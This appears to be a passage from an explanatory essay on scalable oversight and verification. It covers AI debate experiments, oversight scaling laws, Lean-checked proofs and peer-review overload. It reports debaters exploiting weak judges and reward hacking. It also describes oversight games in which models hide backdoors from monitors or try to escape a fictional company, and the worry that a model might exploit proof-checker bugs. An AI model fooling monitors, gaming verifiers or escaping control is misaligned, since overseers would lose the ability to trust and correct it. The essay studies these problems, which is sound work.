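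In all five pairings, the strong model checked answers more accurately than it produced them, but debate helped in only three. In those three, the critic judged answers better than the weaker model did alone, and the judge kept checking after hearing the critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less. A generation-verification gap in the strong model is therefore not enough to help a weaker judge. Five pairings are too few to tell which of the two conditions matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models.

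Gemini 3 Flash is an encouraging case because it could solve only about one puzzle in eight but judged much better with a critic's help. However, the successful judges scored within 3 points of their critics, so a developer who used the critic's verdict directly would have done about as well. A weaker judge would be useful mainly for catching a critic that lies, which this experiment didn't test. The critics gave their own opinions, and their errors were mostly failures to object, whereas a critic trained to win arguments might invent flaws.

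### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who knew little about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

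The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and with roughly 90 people in the debate group, the standard error is about 5 points. The group also started unusually low, and people who guessed again would have risen to about 50% on average. Debate probably corrected some false beliefs, but it didn't make these judges reliable.

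When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confident individuals were also right more often. Of all the single judgments they pooled, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of about the most confident quarter. A developer could therefore train on only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard most of the data.

Debate had a less consistent effect when the judges were language models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges started with far more correct answers than the people did, so debate had fewer errors to correct and a persuasive opponent could overturn more correct answers. This difference may partly explain the contrast between people and models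 in the paper's title.

Carro and colleagues' debaters were not trained to persuade a particular judge. Such training could make people err more often, especially if the winning arguments relied on a weakness that many judges share. Voting would then help less, because it corrects only mistakes that differ from one judge to another.

### Training on a weaker model's judgments

These experiments mostly measure a judge's accuracy without training anything on its verdicts. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, which trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Elasky and colleagues cite this work as evidence that weak supervision can bring out strong abilities.

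A strong model trained on a weak model's labels can outperform the weak model if it already has most of the ability it needs. Suppose a random 20% of the labels are wrong. No simple rule reproduces those errors, so the strong model may learn the correct rule instead. But if the weak model always gets the same kind of question wrong, its errors follow a rule that the strong model can learn too. Training this way doesn't require checking to be easier than producing, because the weak model can label the data with its own answers instead of judging the strong model's.

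Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a strong model learns from the verdicts of a fixed, weaker language model. RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI model instead of people, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. According to Carro and colleagues, this was the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. They also report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved mathematical reasoning by training with a weaker judge, but that the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

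### How oversight changes as the difference in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the supervised system becomes more capable. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent, and rated models in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The guard's chance of winning is

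P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_guard)/400)),

where E is a player's rating in that particular game. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the guard wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

The experiments used four games. In debate, the guard is the judge. In Mafia, one of five players is secretly a killer, and the others try to work out who it is. In the backdoor game, one model hides a malicious change in a program and another looks for it. In the wargame, a model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

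General ability didn't help both sides equally. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the backdoor game, attackers' ratings rose faster with ability than guards' ratings did, because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked at all. Guards detected working backdoors about as often whether a stronger or weaker model wrote them, so stronger models weren't better at hiding their changes.

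Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a still stronger one. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time. For a total difference of 400 points in general ability, the best number of steps gave these estimated chances of success:

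| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games only because a judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time. At this difference in ability, debate is estimated to beat guessing by less than 2 percentage points.

These estimates come from lines fitted to the games' results and depend on the games' rules. In the backdoor games that the models played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest guards. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and a model that had learned deception through training might behave differently. The estimates are too uncertain to predict how often real oversight would fail, but they show that the failure rate depends on the task. A guard can keep up with a stronger opponent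 if extra ability helps detection more than deception, and Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight methods with that property.

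## Observations from practice: machine-checked proofs, peer review and paid work

Judges in the debate experiments had to decide which of two arguments to believe, and they were often wrong. In mathematics, people now accept AI results that hardly any of them could have produced, because they can check these results without trusting anyone's argument.

### A counterexample that is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere. The map can be undone by another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial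 map. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables, found with the company's model Claude Fable.

A map can't be undone if it sends two different points to the same place. Checking a counterexample therefore only requires working out nine derivatives, combining them into the determinant, and confirming that the map sends two given points to the same place. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does this with short Mathematica code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) repeated the check in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and they note that other machine checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

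The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, noted that the counterexample, a polynomial map, is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The map includes terms of degree 7, and each of its three polynomials has 120 possible terms up to that degree. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 maps to try.

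Checking that the map works doesn't show why it works. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen identify simple properties that account for which terms appear in the map, but they leave the choice of coefficients as an open problem.

### What a proof checker establishes

A short counterexample can be enough to disprove a conjecture, but proving one usually takes a long proof. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, made with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A relatively small program called the kernel checks the steps. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in such a language, because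 the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Nine days before the Lean community's verdict, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena, with four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to all four:

1. **Is the formal statement correct?** Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described. Alpöge therefore couldn't word it to suit the proof.
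2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann Hypothesis for 160 years, but checking the proof took very little time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled on the day of release, and that one independent checker then went through the full proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author can add axioms, including one that assumes the conclusion.

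Proof checkers can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how AI agents became very effective at finding them, including in Lean's kernel. Some users worried that a model asked to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead, which would be overoptimization against a verifier that people treat as perfect. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports never having seen a model try this unless explicitly told to.

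Breitner supervised Claude in building con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A compiler bug could also make con-leche fail, so Breitner made a second version in another programming language. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if several programs written by different people all missed the error.

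Machine checking still needs powerful hardware. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a 13-million-line Lean proof that Claude had written in 11 days. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But experts had needed months to verify the first proof of the theorem, which was 129 pages by Andrew Wiles.

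In all these cases the producer does extra work to make the answer easy to check, like the contractor earlier who had to supply the prime factors along with their product. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the same with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. But of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, more than half came without Lean code. According to Buzzard, OpenAI has since retracted three of those because of a sign error.

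### What people still have to read

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes it false.

That mistake is harmless in practice, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone had added the condition that c is smaller than a, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof under the famous name.

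For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read very little. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the main results, including an extension to related functions, which the release states in its own words instead of Mathlib's. Two of the lines require a number to be strictly greater than 0 and would be false with "at least 0", so a reader has to pay attention to individual symbols.

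Other statements are much longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in its statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of its most exotic groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because the list is supposed to be complete, so a badly defined group would probably leave a real one off and make the theorem false.

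Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed that it did.

A certificate also doesn't help anyone understand the proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news article, reported two days after the release that nobody had yet understood it. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This version is less than a hundredth of the original length but still far longer than Wiles's paper. Mathematicians want to know which ideas made the proof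 work and where else they apply, and no one has a program that checks for that.

### Software that provably doesn't crash

Programs can have formal proofs too, but it is harder to state what a program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

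The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes, instead of writing specifications from scratch. Claude had to prove that the same test program would not crash on any input up to a certain size, whereas fuzzing can try only some inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

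EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee, which covers 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. Within those limits, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It might still give wrong answers, since an image decoder that returned a black square for every file would satisfy the same property.

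A stronger property can also leave out something important. The blog kirancodes.me discusses a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte gives back the original. That is most of what a user wants, but the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

More ambitious guarantees need longer specifications. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several security properties, such as keeping past messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rely on about 26,000 lines that specify the properties and describe how the processor behaves, and Lean cannot check that these lines are accurate.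 People have to trust only one line for every 250 that Lean's kernel checks, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

Specifications sometimes contain errors. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), written in a public dispute with the company Cryspen, reports that Cryspen's formal specification of an encryption standard computed a different function from the one in the standard. By this account, the error had been there since the first version in August 2024. A proof that the program matched the specification might have exposed it, but Cryspen's tools had been set to assume the match instead of proving it.

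In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their employer sells help with this, but the cases above support their claim. Proof checkers have made it almost effortless to check a proof against its specification, but checking the specification and assumptions themselves depends on criteria that people may never have written down.

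### When reviewers can't keep up

Most research has no machine-checkable proof, and journals and conferences rely on people to judge it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let authors make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee feared a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own work.

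The numbers support the first fear:

| Venue | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| STOC | about 800 in both 2025 and 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 |
| arXiv (preprints), per month | about half as many two years earlier | 40,363 in September 2026 |

STOC's committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, but the public list exceeded that range even though each author could appear on at most five papers. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the 99 committee members would have about 17 papers to read, although outside reviewers share the work. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year. AI is probably not the only cause, since ICLR was already growing fast.

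The preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the limit a stopgap and described a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that October. STOC adds to this load because it requires authors to submit every paper to arXiv first.

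The gap in labor between producing work and checking it can disappear because producing it takes less labor, even if checking gets no harder. Suppose writing a paper takes six months and reviewing it takes three days. A hundred reviewers can then easily handle the work of a hundred authors. If AI lets each author finish a paper in a day, reviewing still takes three days, which is now three times as long as writing.

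STOC responded by shifting some of the work back to authors. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers can notice that a speaker doesn't understand a proof much faster than they can find a mistake in it. But the test measures the author's understanding, so reviewers will reject some correct and important results. The committee accepts this because it also wants a conference where people can learn from each other.

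Other venues limit submissions based on whether authors can help with reviewing. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows up to 25 papers per author, but from 2027 only one of these can be a paper with no author qualified to review. Reviewers can use AI too. STOC allows this as long as it doesn't replace their own judgment, and because STOC has decided to make submissions public, reviewers can show them to a language model without breaching confidentiality. AI may therefore make reviewing take less work too, though a model won't help much if it misses the same mistakes as the one that wrote the paper.

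### Paid work without an answer key

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid people to do. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

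The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, even though the work is hard to verify. A person has to open and judge each piece, which is slow, and two clients may want different things. This seems to conflict with Wei's verifier's law, which ties the ease of training AI on a task to how easily the result can be verified.

There are several ways to reconcile the two. Agents may have learned useful skills, such as writing code, on tasks that programs can check, and then applied them to freelance work. Developers can also train on judgments from people or from language models using rubrics, which worked for fiction and health advice in earlier experiments. The index's judges can also compare the agent's work with a professional's, which is easier than judging it on its own. The law would be easier to test if it predicted how much slower progress should be on harder-to-verify tasks.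 Without such a prediction, 41.3% could count as surprisingly high or as evidence that freelance work still lags behind mathematics.

The index also cannot show which change in the agents produced the improvement. Between the two measurements, developers changed the models' size, training data, training methods and tools, and nobody trained a matching agent without verifiers. The mathematical results also suffer from selection bias, because failed attempts usually don't make the news. We can't calculate a success rate from the 722 papers from OpenAI without knowing how many problems its models tried.

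Single cases are better suited to testing claims that something is impossible. The Riemann proof is enough to refute the idea that people can only verify work they could have produced themselves, at least where they can agree on a formal statement. To find out whether easy checking also made the model good at proofs, developers could train two copies of one model with the same amount of computation. One would learn by imitating finished Lean proofs, and the other from whether the kernel accepts the proofs it attempts. Developers would then test both on theorems that neither had seen.
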